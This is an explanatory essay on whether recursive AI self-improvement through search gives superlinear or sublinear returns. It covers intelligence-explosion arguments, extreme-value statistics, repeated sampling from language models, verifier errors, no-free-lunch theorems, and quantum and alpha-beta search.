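# Does recursive self-improvement through search yield superlinear or sublinear returns?

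## What does it mean for self-improvement by search to have superlinear or sublinear returns?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps produce a better system, which is in turn better at producing the next. The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He had said much the same in a 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*.

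Good's argument doesn't specify how much better each machine would be than the one before it. Suppose the second machine improves on the first by 10 per cent, the third on the second by 1 per cent, the fourth on the third by 0.1 per cent, and so on. Improvement never stops, but the total comes to about 11 per cent. The philosopher David Chalmers, who restated Good's argument in *The Singularity* (2010), called the premise that would rule this out the "proportionality thesis": a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems that the machine can design. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats the truth of that premise as the open question. The question is about returns, meaning how much improvement a given effort produces, and whether that improvement grows or shrinks as the system gets better.

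### Self-improvement as a search

Suppose a program spends most of its time sorting lists and can write 1,000 different versions of its own sorting routine. Those versions are its search space, the set of candidates it chooses from. The generator is the part of the program that writes them. The verifier is the test that tells better candidates from worse ones, here a clock that times each version on the same lists. Timing one version once is an evaluation, the basic unit of search effort. *Organon* (2026), a paper on program search for scientific discovery, describes the same setup in symbols, with a space of admissible programs, a function that scores each program, a fixed budget of attempts, and a rule that the search returns the best-scoring program found.

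The program keeps its current routine until it finds a faster one, so its best speed never falls. *EliteTable* (2026) points out, for a similar search over control programs, that this rule does not guarantee that new candidates get better. With only 1,000 versions, the program could time them all. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that such exhaustive checking is reliable when the list of proposals is finite and known and every test is sure to end, but real design spaces are far too large for it.

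None of this is recursive yet. A faster sorting routine speeds up the search for an even faster one only if the search itself relies on sorting. If the program just sorts invoices for a customer, the routine helps the customer but the next search takes as long as the last. The defining test in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) is whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement.

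Wang (2018), in *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, defines recursive self-improvement as a search over a finite set of programs. Each program has a score and proposes programs from the set with fixed probabilities. When the current program proposes one with a better score, that program takes over as the generator. Wang's example has four programs, one of which is the target. A program that proposes all four with equal probability needs 4 proposals on average to reach the target, while another that proposes the target three-quarters of the time needs only 1⅓. If the first program hands over to the second whenever it proposes it, the average falls from 4 to 2⅔. These counts leave out the work of computing the scores, which already encode how far each program is from the target. Wang concedes that in his simulations, computing the scores took longer than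 trying every program would have.

A loop can also be recursive in form without continuing to improve. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives the example of an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster, applied to its own source code. The first pass might make it 20 per cent faster and the second 3 per cent, and after a few more passes there is nothing left to gain, because running faster does not give the compiler any new optimisations. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) reports a distinction from Duan and colleagues between structural recursion, in which an inherited change controls a later round of improvement, and effective recursion, which yields better successors for a comparable budget.

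### Three different questions about returns

Returns are linear if doubling the input doubles the output, sublinear if the output less than doubles, and superlinear if it more than doubles. But people use these terms for at least three different pairs of inputs and outputs.

In the strict sense, returns to search describe how the quality of the best candidate found grows with the number of evaluations while the searcher stays the same. Suppose the sorting program typically finds a version 5 per cent faster than the current routine after testing 25 versions, 10 per cent faster after 100, and 20 per cent faster after 400. Four times the evaluations produce twice the gain, so these returns are sublinear. The exact curve depends on how the quality of the candidates is distributed, but it usually flattens somewhat.

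Adding processors shortens the elapsed time. Each version can be timed independently, so four processors finish the 100 timings in six hours instead of twenty-four, a linear parallel speed-up of 4. The total work is still 100 evaluations and the gain is still 10 per cent. Someone who reports that search "scales linearly" with hardware may mean only this speed-up, which is compatible with sublinear returns to evaluations.

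Neither answer settles whether progress speeds up as the system improves. Let *A* stand for the program's speed, with *A* = 1 at the start. Once a day it adopts the best routine it has found and writes 1,000 fresh versions of that. At *A* = 4 it can time 400 versions a day instead of 100. What it gains from them depends on whether improvements come as percentages of the current speed or as fixed amounts:

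| Speed *A* | Versions timed per day | Daily gain in *A* if improvements are percentages | Daily gain in *A* if improvements are fixed amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 400 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 900 | 2.70 | 0.30 |

With percentage improvements, a program four times as fast makes progress eight times as fast. This is superlinear, even though the returns to one more evaluation each day are as sublinear as they were at the start. With fixed improvements and the same search curve, a program four times as fast makes progress only twice as fast. The program with percentage improvements passes *A* = 4 on day 11, and the one with fixed improvements passes it on day 21. If the rate of progress had stayed exactly proportional to the level, at 10 per cent a day, the program would have passed *A* = 4 on day 15.

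A program's search can have diminishing returns while its self-improvement accelerates. Anyone who argues that diminishing returns rule out acceleration also needs a premise about how gains scale with the level the program has reached.

The usual way to write this down, which the philosopher Toby Ord sets out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), is an equation for the rate of change of *A*:

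d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

Here *k* is a constant, and *r* determines how *A* grows. When *r* = 1, growth is exponential. When *r* is between 0 and 1, *A* grows faster than linearly but slower than exponentially; the case of fixed improvements above has *r* = ½, which gives quadratic growth. When *r* is greater than 1, the growth rate keeps rising and the curve has a vertical asymptote at a finite date, which Ord calls a singularity in the mathematical sense. The percentage case has *r* = 1½, and with *k* = 0.1 the asymptote falls on day 20.

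No actual program reaches infinite *A*, because one that updates once a day takes only finitely many finite steps before day 20. The sorting program also runs out of candidates. At some point after it passes *A* = 10 on day 16, it starts timing all 1,000 versions every day. From then on its daily gain stays at about 32 per cent, so its growth changes from superlinear to exponential.

"Superlinear" also means something different from "fast". Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the old human pace.

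### The two positions

Sceptics hold that search spaces are exponentially large and that the easy gains are found first, so effort put back into self-improvement yields less each time and the process gradually stops. They cite tasks such as chess, Go and protein folding, where exponential growth in hardware has brought only linear gains in performance, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis*.

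People who expect an intelligence explosion argue that humans could never use their discoveries to improve their own brains, while an AI can use its gains to get more hardware, faster processing and better algorithms for its own thinking. They expect the returns on this "cognitive reinvestment", as Yudkowsky calls it, to raise an AI's growth curve well above any human one.

### The problem of units

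"Linear gains in performance" needs a unit of performance, and chess shows how much hangs on the choice. Chess players have ratings on the Elo scale, named after Arpad Elo, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64 per cent. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, as *ArtifactArena* (2026), which rates AI-built artefacts on the same scale, spells out. Underneath the rating lies a simpler number, the player's strength, such that the odds of one player beating another are just the ratio of their strengths. The rating is a logarithm of it:

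Elo rating = 400 × log₁₀(strength), up to an arbitrary constant

*On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) follows chess programs from a rating of about 1500 in the mid-1960s to an estimated 3200 in 2011 and finds the slope "strikingly linear". The programs gained roughly 38 points a year. In terms of strength, the same 1,700-point gain made them about 18,000 times stronger, doubling every three years or so, which is exponential growth. Both descriptions predict the same game results. Ord concludes that it is unclear whether progress is best described as linear or exponential.

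The computer scientist Ed Felten had already addressed this objection in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). He granted that an exponentiated rating makes identical predictions, but defended Elo as the natural unit because it long predates the debate about AI and because the US Chess Federation spaces its classes of players evenly along it, 200 points apart. Those reasons give little support to a forecast about machine design. But the exponentiated rating is no better justified as the natural unit, since ten times the odds of winning at chess does not mean ten times the ability to do anything else.

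The choice of unit matters because Felten's wider argument depends on it. In an earlier Princeton CITP post, he reasoned that if machine design is like chess, a machine's performance as a designer grows only as the logarithm of its intelligence, and there is no explosion. But *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) notes that a rating that grows as the logarithm of some input is equivalent to a strength that grows as a power of that input. The exponent can be above or below 1, and we can't tell from the chess record alone which unit applies to machine design.

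Some claims don't depend on the unit used to measure quality. Candidates keep the same ranking under any sensible unit, and the parallel speed-up doesn't change because it is a ratio of two times.

Whether the returns to search are sublinear depends on how performance is measured. If a system's accuracy on a test rises from 90 to 99 to 99.9 per cent as its computing budget grows by equal factors, the gain shrinks from 9 percentage points to 0.9. Measured by the number of nines, however, the two gains are equal. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, show that many common measures with a ceiling have a closely related measure without one, and that switching between the two can reverse conclusions about the value of extra computing power.

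Whether progress is superlinear depends just as much on the unit of measurement. Ord considers a measure that grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 the next and 30 the month after. If the pattern continued, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05*t*²), faster than any exponential, and its rate of progress would rise more than in proportion to its level. The logarithm of the measure, however, grows quadratically, as 0.05*t*². On that scale, doubling the level raises the rate of progress by only 41 per cent, so the same history is sublinear. Some recent models of AI research avoid the worst of this problem by letting *A* stand for computational efficiency instead of intelligence, but Ord remarks that they then describe an explosion of AI labour and leave out intelligence itself.

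Whether there is a singularity depends less on the choice of measure. If a quantity grows without limit by a certain date, its logarithm also grows without limit by that date. In the continuous version of the sorting example, both the program's speed and its logarithm become infinite on day 20. Ord calls two measures "similar" when unlimited growth in either implies unlimited growth in the other, and shows that if there is a singularity under one measure, there is also one under any similar measure.

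Many measures are not similar in this sense. The average time a machine runs between failures can rise to infinity while the share of tasks it gets right only reaches 100 per cent. Ord puts the time horizon in much the same class. This widely used measure from the evaluation organisation METR rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in human working time. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in METR's test, but it might still lack abilities the test doesn't measure, such as creativity or learning from few examples.

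## How much does the best result improve as more candidates are tried?

The simplest searcher draws *n* candidates from a fixed distribution and keeps the one that a perfect verifier ranks highest. Nothing it finds affects what it proposes next, so the 1,000th candidate is as good on average as the first. On average, each new candidate improves the best result by no more than the previous candidate did. How quickly the gains shrink depends on how common exceptionally good candidates are.

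### Why each candidate adds no more than the last

Rolling a die several times and keeping the highest roll is a search of this kind. One roll gives 3.5 on average. A second roll raises the average best by 0.97, a third by 0.49 and a fourth by 0.29. Later rolls are just as high on average as the first, but each one helps only by the amount it exceeds the best so far, which tends to rise with more rolls.

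The same reasoning works for any distribution with a finite mean. If the best of the first *n* candidates has quality *M*ₙ, a new candidate of quality *x* raises the best by *x* − *M*ₙ when *x* is greater than *M*ₙ, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

Now suppose that candidate *n* + 1 arrives one place early, when the set holds only *n* − 1 candidates. The best of the smaller set can't be higher than the best of the larger one, so the candidate adds at least as much there as it would have added in its proper place. But at that point it has exactly the same prospects as candidate *n*, the one that really does arrive then. So on average candidate *n* adds at least as much as candidate *n* + 1. With E for the average, this is

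E[*M*ₙ] − E[*M*ₙ₋₁] ≥ E[*M*ₙ₊₁] − E[*M*ₙ]

A curve with this property is concave, meaning it can bend down or run straight but never bends up. If the searcher already has something to improve on, like the sorting routine in the earlier example, the same proof holds with that incumbent included in every set. The gain over the incumbent starts at zero, so by concavity, doubling the number of candidates at most doubles the gain.

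The proof requires only that any two candidates be interchangeable in the order of arrival, as cards dealt from a shuffled deck are, so the draws don't have to be independent. It therefore also covers a searcher that works through a finite space in random order without repeating itself. A fixed searcher's returns are at best linear, and this searcher reaches that limit in the special case where just one candidate beats the incumbent. If there are 1,000 candidates, every test from the first to the last has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one that finds it.

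Changing the unit of quality can't make the expected returns to a fixed search superlinear either. Any increasing rescaling keeps the candidates' values in the same order, and the proof still applies if the rescaled values have a finite mean. If the faces of the die count as their squares, the second roll adds 6.8 to the expected best result and the third adds 3.9. The choice between Elo ratings and strengths determines whether progress in chess was linear or exponential, but the expected returns to a fixed search aren't superlinear in either unit.

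The rescaling has to come before the averaging, though. If each attempt at a problem has a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which flattens out towards 100 per cent. Counted in nines (90 per cent is one nine, 99 per cent is two), it grows linearly, by one nine for about every 22 attempts. But nines measure the reliability of the whole search, not the value of any single candidate.

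### How fast the best result grows

A concave curve can be nearly straight, or it can flatten almost immediately. For any distribution without ties, each of *n* independent draws is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the latest draw sets a new record is 1/*n*. A hundred draws produce about 5 records on average, counting the first draw, and a million produce about 14. The amount by which each record improves on the previous one depends on the distribution.

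| Distribution of quality | Growth of the expected best | *n* = 100 | *n* = 10,000 | *n* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | *n*/(*n* + 1) | 0.990 | 0.9999 | 0.999999 |
| Normal, in standard deviations above the mean | near √(2 ln *n*) | 2.5 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Exponential with mean 1 | near ln *n* | 5.2 | 9.8 | 14.4 |
| Pareto with exponent 2 and minimum 1 | near 1.77√*n* | 18 | 177 | 1,772 |

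A uniform distribution has a best possible value, and each new record covers on average half the remaining distance to it. After 100 draws, almost no further improvement is possible.

A normal distribution has no upper limit, but new records beat the old ones by smaller margins as the best improves. A draw that beats a best of 2.5 standard deviations does so by 0.32 on average, while one that beats a best of 4.9 does so by only 0.19. The formula √(2 ln *n*) is an upper bound on the expected best of *n* draws, and it becomes accurate slowly as *n* grows. At *n* = 100 it gives 3.0, while the exact calculation gives 2.508, according to the page *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. The page's estimate for the best of ten billion draws is only 6.4 standard deviations.

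For an exponential distribution with mean 1, each new record beats the previous one by 1 on average, because the distribution above any threshold is the whole distribution shifted up. Draw number *n* has a 1/*n* chance of setting a record, so it adds exactly 1/*n* to the best result on average. Each hundredfold increase in draws therefore adds about 4.6.

A Pareto distribution has a much heavier tail. With exponent 2, the share of candidates better than *x* is 1/*x*², and a new record is on average twice the old one. Records still become rarer, but each improvement tends to be larger, which partly makes up for it. A hundredfold increase in draws therefore multiplies the best result by 10. The search curve of the earlier sorting program had this shape, since its gain doubled whenever the number of tests quadrupled.

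For a Pareto distribution with exponent *α* above 1, the expected best grows as *n*^(1/*α*), which comes close to linear as *α* falls towards 1. At *α* = 1 or below, the mean is infinite and the concavity proof no longer applies. The median best can then grow faster than the number of draws, as it does with *α* = ½, where it grows as *n*². A finite search space has a finite mean because it has a best member, but its values could still follow a tail with *α* below 1 over a long range. The best result in a typical run would then improve at an accelerating rate for a while, even though the average over all runs, which includes a few lucky early finds, is concave.

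These examples cover the main possibilities. By the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, if the distribution of the best of *n* draws, suitably rescaled, approaches a fixed shape as *n* grows, that shape belongs to one of three families. Normal and exponential tails lead to the Gumbel family, power-law tails to the Fréchet, and many bounded distributions to the Weibull. The economists Samuel Kortum and Charles Jones have used the same dependence on the tail in models of economic growth.

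### A logarithmic limit and how to escape it

A short proof shows that, for a large class of distributions, the best result grows at most logarithmically with the number of candidates. Suppose that the average of e^(*tX*), where *X* is the quality of one candidate, is finite for some positive number *t*, and call this average *m*(*t*).

1. The exponential function curves upwards, so e^(*t*E[*M*ₙ]) is at most the average of e^(*tM*ₙ). This is Jensen's inequality.
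2. e^(*tM*ₙ) is one of the *n* positive numbers e^(*tX*₁), …, e^(*tX*ₙ), so it is at most their sum.
3. The average of that sum is *n* × *m*(*t*).

Taking logarithms and dividing by *t* gives

E[*M*ₙ] ≤ (ln *n* + ln *m*(*t*)) / *t*

With *t* fixed, only ln *n* changes as the search continues, so each doubling of the number of candidates raises the limit by the same amount, (ln 2)/*t*. Steady progress would therefore need exponential growth in the number of candidates. For the standard normal distribution, *m*(*t*) is e^(*t*²/2), and choosing the best *t* for each *n* tightens the limit to √(2 ln *n*). The proof doesn't assume that the candidates are independent, so the limit also holds when they resemble each other.

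The expected best result can grow faster than logarithmically only if the distribution of candidate scores *X* has a heavy tail, as a Pareto distribution does. A heavy tail falls more slowly than any exponential, so the average of e^(*tX*) is infinite for every positive *t*. Even with a heavy tail, the expected best is still concave in the number of candidates as long as the mean is finite.

A heavy tail helps only if the verifier can identify exceptional candidates. Suppose the verifier's score is the true quality plus a random error. If quality and error are both normal with the same spread, the top-scoring candidate out of 100 is on average 1.8 standard deviations above the mean in quality, instead of 2.5 with an error-free verifier, and the curve of quality against number of candidates keeps its shape. If quality is normal but the errors have a heavy tail, the highest scores come mostly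 from large errors. As the search grows, the selected candidate's average quality eventually falls back towards that of a random draw. Its average score still rises along a concave curve, because the proof applies to any number that the search maximises.

### Repeated sampling from language models

Language models make this kind of search easy to run, because a model can answer the same question many times with some randomness in its wording and reasoning. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (*Large Language Monkeys*, 2024) drew up to 10,000 answers per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer. If a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, coverage is the expected best of *n* answers, averaged over problems. If the answers are independent, coverage has to be concave in *n*.

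| Model and task | Coverage with few samples | Coverage with many samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B on programming-contest problems | 0.02% (1 sample) | 7.1% (10,000) |
| Pythia-160M on maths word problems | 0.27% (1 sample) | 57% (10,000) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct on maths word problems | 82.9% (100 samples) | 98.44% (10,000) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on software issues from GitHub | 15.9% (1 sample) | 56% (250) |

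The increases are large, but all are sublinear. Taking 10,000 times as many samples raised Gemma's coverage about 350-fold, and taking 250 times as many raised DeepSeek's 3.5-fold. Even so, the 56 per cent on GitHub issues beat the best single-attempt result of the time, 43 per cent. The Pythia models solved no programming-contest problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

Brown and colleagues found that the formula coverage ≈ exp(*ak*^*b*), where *k* is the number of samples and *a* and *b* are fitted constants, described most of the curves, though it fitted Llama-3-8B-Instruct poorly on formal maths proofs. Under this formula, once coverage is high, the share of unsolved problems shrinks roughly as a power of *k*. That is odd, because on any one problem the chance of failing every time falls exponentially, as (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the chance of success on one attempt.

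Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the difference. They plotted the Pythia results for each of 128 maths problems and confirmed that each problem's failure rate falls exponentially. The average falls more slowly because the problems vary in difficulty. The easy problems are solved early, leaving a group of very hard ones.

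For example, if the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after *k* attempts is 1/(*k* + 1), or 10 per cent after 9 attempts and 1 per cent after 99. If every problem had a success rate of one half, the failure rate after 9 attempts would be 0.2 per cent. In general, Schaeffer and colleagues proved that if the number of problems with success rates near *p* is proportional to *p*^(*b*−1) when *p* is small, the share left unsolved falls as *k*^(−*b*). The converse also holds under mild conditions.

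Variation in difficulty also makes the average success rate a misleading guide to how many problems repeated attempts will solve. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) calculated that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves the average problem in the maths set 27 per cent of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96 per cent of them. The success rates on individual problems imply 61 per cent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proved that, for the same average success rate, any spread in difficulty lowers coverage for two or more attempts.

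The shape of the curve beyond the last measured sample is much less certain. In *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, Singh and Singh (2026) constructed two distributions of difficulty that produce identical results at 64 attempts per problem. As the number of attempts, *k*, increases further, the failure rate falls as a power of *k* under one distribution and eventually falls exponentially under the other. Only more attempts at each problem can distinguish the two, however many problems are tested. Singh and Singh also used samples released by Brown and colleagues to calculate which failure rates at 1,000 attempts would be consistent with the results of 16 attempts per problem. Across four combinations of model and task, the highest possible rate ranged from 1.5 to more than 2,600 times the lowest.

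The same problem affects claims about what a model can't do. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) compares models before and after compression, and uses 2,048 attempts per problem on a 2026 maths competition. Even with that many attempts, it cautions that a success nobody has observed may be rare rather than impossible.

These experiments measure how quickly rare successes turn up. None of them can show whether the quality of AI-generated designs has a heavy tail, because coverage can't exceed 100 per cent. Measuring the tail would require tasks with an open-ended score, such as the running time of a program. The evidence is also less varied than the number of papers suggests, because Iyengar and Singh and Singh both reanalyse samples from the 2024 experiment.

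### When the verifier makes mistakes

Higher coverage is useful only if someone can pick out the correct answer. Proof checkers can do this for formal proofs, but most tasks have no such tool. Brown and colleagues tried choosing the most common answer, choosing the answer that a separate scoring model rated highest, and combining the two methods. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on maths problems rose by more than 15 percentage points. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy from any of the three methods was from 40.50 to 41.41 per cent.

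Voting stalls because it converges on the model's most common answer. If that answer is wrong, more samples only make it more likely to win the vote. Bay and Yearick found that the vote usually settles within a few dozen samples and can get worse after that.

A verifier that accepts or rejects each answer has a different limit, for which Iyengar gives an exact formula. Let *a* be the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and *s* the chance that it is accepted at all. If the searcher submits a random accepted answer, it succeeds after *N* attempts with probability

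(*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*)

The second factor rises to 1 as the number of attempts grows. The first factor, *a*/*s*, is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and it does not depend on the number of attempts.

Suppose 10 per cent of attempts are correct, and the verifier accepts every correct answer and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts it accepts 100 correct answers and 45 wrong ones, so the searcher can never succeed more than 69 per cent of the time. It reaches 55 per cent after 10 attempts and is practically at the limit after 100. The rarer the correct answers, the lower the limit:

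| Share of attempts that are correct | Limit if the verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers | Limit if it accepts 0.1% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 99% |
| 1% | 17% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 50% |

A long search is most useful when good candidates are rare, which is also when even a small rate of false acceptances does the most damage. To keep the same limit when good candidates are ten times rarer, the verifier must accept wrong answers about a tenth as often. False acceptances hardly matter in a short search. Iyengar shows that they lower the success rate by at most *N* times the rate at which the verifier accepts wrong answers, so at a rate of 0.1 per cent, ten attempts lose at most 1 percentage point.

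*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this limit on short programming tasks. It used the tasks' original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of hidden tests to decide which programs were correct. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more likely to be wrong. Some of the weaker models therefore couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they made.

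Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was 5 or fewer for all four models they plotted, even though the calculation treated computing as free. The models usually solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so further attempts went to the hard tasks, where a program that passed was more likely to be wrong. The best number varied a good deal between model families, and with small penalties it was much higher for some.

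More checking doesn't always fix the problem, because verifiers tend to make the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data, at least six of eight language models acting as judges accepted a third of the wrong answers to one set of maths problems. Taking a majority vote among judges lowers the limit whenever the vote raises the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones. This happened on the maths problems but not on a set of science questions. *Verification Trap* (2026) reports a similar result for tests used to check programming tasks whose descriptions contain a false premise. On one benchmark, raising the number of model-written tests from 5 to 30 barely changed how often the search chose a wrong program when a correct one was among the 64 candidates.

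Verifiers are more likely to accept wrong answers from stronger generators than from weaker ones, an earlier finding that Iyengar confirmed on three sets of programming tasks. Stronger generators produce fewer wrong answers, so their accepted answers can still be more reliable. But a verifier's error rate measured with today's generator may not hold for the next one. For verifiers that give a score, Iyengar traces the effect to where the acceptance threshold is set, which suggests that resetting the threshold as the generator improves could help.

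### The assumption that self-improvement breaks

If the verifier is perfect and the searcher never changes, the expected quality of the best result can't grow superlinearly with the number of candidates evaluated. This holds for every distribution of candidate quality with a finite mean, whether the searcher draws candidates one after another or all at once. If the verifier is imperfect, the true quality of the chosen result can stop improving as more candidates are tried.

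The concavity proof requires every candidate to come from the same distribution. A self-improving search breaks this requirement because a good candidate can change the generator, which changes the distribution of every later candidate.

Returns can be much larger when each new best candidate shifts the distribution from which later ones are drawn. Suppose candidate quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the distribution stays centred on the starting point, the best of 100 draws is about 2.5 above the start. If it instead recentres on each new best, every draw has an even chance of being an improvement and raises the best by 0.4 on average, however far the search has come. After 100 draws the best is about 40 above the start, and the returns are linear.

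The second searcher gains so much more only because its generator improves by the full amount of every find. Real generators may improve by less, or not at all. Brown and colleagues' coverage curves give one indication of how much a better generator helps. When they plotted coverage against the logarithm of the number of samples, models from the same family had curves of similar shape, shifted sideways. Switching to a stronger model in the same family therefore had roughly the same effect on coverage as multiplying the number of samples by a constant factor.

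## How hard is a very large finite space to search, and how much does structure help?

Blind search can find a very good candidate in a huge space, but it has almost no chance of finding the best one. Suppose exactly one of *N* candidates is the target, and testing the others gives no hint of where it is. A searcher that never tests a candidate twice is equally likely to find the target on any of the *N* tests, so it needs (*N* + 1)/2 tests on average.

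With 100 on/off switches to set, *N* is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a billion evaluations a second, the search takes 20 trillion years on average, more than a thousand times the age of the universe. A trillion such machines would finish in 20 years, but 40 more switches would bring the time back to over 20 trillion years.

Search takes far fewer evaluations when many candidates are good enough. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* shows that if *T* of the *N* candidates are good enough, finding one takes (*N* + 1)/(*T* + 1) evaluations on average. If one in every million candidates is good enough, that is about a million evaluations, whether *N* is a billion or 2¹⁰⁰.

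If the best candidate in a space of *N* has rank 1, the best of *n* tested candidates has an expected rank of (*N* + 1)/(*n* + 1). This is because the tested candidates split the *N* − *n* untested ones into *n* + 1 groups: those better than every tested candidate, those between the best and the second best, and so on. The groups have the same average size, so on average (*N* − *n*)/(*n* + 1) untested candidates are better than the best tested one. After a billion tests in the space of 2¹⁰⁰, the best result is typically in the top billionth, but on average more than 10²¹ better candidates remain. Doubling the number of tests roughly halves the expected rank. How much quality that adds depends on the tail of the distribution, as it did for repeated draws.

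### No free lunch

These averages are the same in whatever order the searcher tests the candidates. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a far more general result. Let *f* be a function that gives every candidate a score, with finitely many candidates and finitely many possible scores. Take any two search algorithms *a* and *b* that never test the same candidate twice, and rate them by any measure that depends only on the scores they have seen. Then for every number of tests *m* and every result *k*,

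number of functions on which *a* achieves *k* after *m* tests = number of functions on which *b* achieves *k* after *m* tests

where the count runs over every possible function *f*. If all functions are equally likely, every algorithm has the same average performance. An algorithm that climbs towards better scores does no better than one that deliberately heads for worse ones.

A small case shows why. With four candidates and scores of 0 or 1, there are 16 possible functions. After the searcher sees two scores, four functions remain, and each untested candidate scores 1 in exactly two of them. The next test is therefore equally likely to score 0 or 1, whatever the searcher has seen.

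The theorem also holds for some smaller sets of functions. Igel and Toussaint describe a sharper version, in which all algorithms perform equally well on average over a set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if, for each function it contains, it also contains every function made by shuffling that function's scores among the candidates.

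Few sets meet this condition. In the example with four candidates, only 31 of the 65,535 non-empty sets of functions do. This count alone is weak evidence about real problems, because nobody picks those at random from all possible sets. Igel and Toussaint make a better argument, which is that neighbouring candidates in real problems have similar scores. For example, swapping two stops on a long delivery route usually changes its length only a little. Shuffling the lengths among the routes would put some of the shortest routes next to the longest, which never happens with real distances, so the set of real routing problems isn't closed under permutation.

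Once the condition fails, some algorithms must do better than others, but the theorem doesn't show which ones or by how much. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) adds that performance also differs among algorithms that revisit candidates, as many practical ones do. The theorem rules out a searcher that is better at every conceivable problem, but a self-improving system only needs to get better at the problems it faces.

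### The quantum limit

A quantum computer can speed up even a blind search. It holds all *N* candidates at once, and each has an amplitude, a number whose square is the chance of observing that candidate. Every amplitude starts at 1/√*N*.

Grover's algorithm, which the computer scientist Lov Grover published in 1996, then repeats two steps. The first uses one query to reverse the sign of the target's amplitude, and the second reflects every amplitude about the average. The first round roughly triples the target's amplitude, and each further round adds about 2/√*N* to it. As long as *k* is small, the chance of finding the target after *k* rounds is about 4*k*²/*N*, compared with *k*/*N* for a classical search. The search needs on the order of √*N* rounds. For 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, that is about 2⁵⁰ rounds, which a hypothetical quantum computer running a billion rounds a second would finish in about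 two weeks.

As long as the chance of success is small, doubling the number of rounds quadruples it. Returns are therefore superlinear even though the searcher never changes. The concavity proof rules this out for repeated draws, but it doesn't apply here because the rounds aren't separate draws, and observing the candidates partway through would end the build-up.

Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues (1996), in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing*, proved that a quantum algorithm needs at least on the order of √*N* rounds to search *N* candidates if it can learn about a candidate only by testing it. With 200 switches, even the quantum search needs about 2¹⁰⁰ rounds.

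Their proof does not rule out quantum methods that use the structure of a problem, as Peter Shor's method for factoring large numbers does. NP-complete problems have solutions that are easy to check, but nobody knows a method that solves every instance quickly. According to *Quantum Computational Complexity* (2008), there is little hope that their structure allows an efficient quantum method, though nobody has proved that it doesn't.

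### Ruling out many candidates at once

In most useful spaces, one evaluation gives information about many candidates. Take a two-player game with *b* possible moves in each position. An exhaustive search *d* moves ahead compares *b*^*d* final positions. Alpha-beta search, a standard method in chess programs, reaches the same decision by examining fewer. Suppose the program finds that, after move A, the opponent's best reply leaves it with a score of 3. The first reply it examines to move B leaves it with 2. The opponent could choose that reply, so B is worth at most 2, and the program can skip all the other replies to B.

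If the program always examines the best move first, it needs only about 2*b*^(*d*/2) final positions when *d* is even. The Chessprogramming wiki credits the exact formula to Michael Levin in 1961. Chess has about 35 moves in a typical position:

| Moves ahead | Final positions without pruning | With ideal alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3.0 million |
| 16 | 5.1 × 10²⁴ | 4.5 trillion |

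With ideal pruning, searching 8 moves ahead takes about twice as much computation as searching 4 moves ahead without pruning. The computation still grows exponentially, but each extra move multiplies it by about 6 instead of 35.

How much alpha-beta reduces the search depends entirely on guessing which moves are good and trying them first. With the worst possible order, it doesn't reduce the search at all, according to the University of St Andrews' *Theoretical Results*. Real programs order moves well, and several have come within 50 per cent of the smallest possible search. A good ordering rule also helps more in deeper searches, cutting the work by a factor of 750,000 at 8 moves ahead and by more than a trillion at 16.

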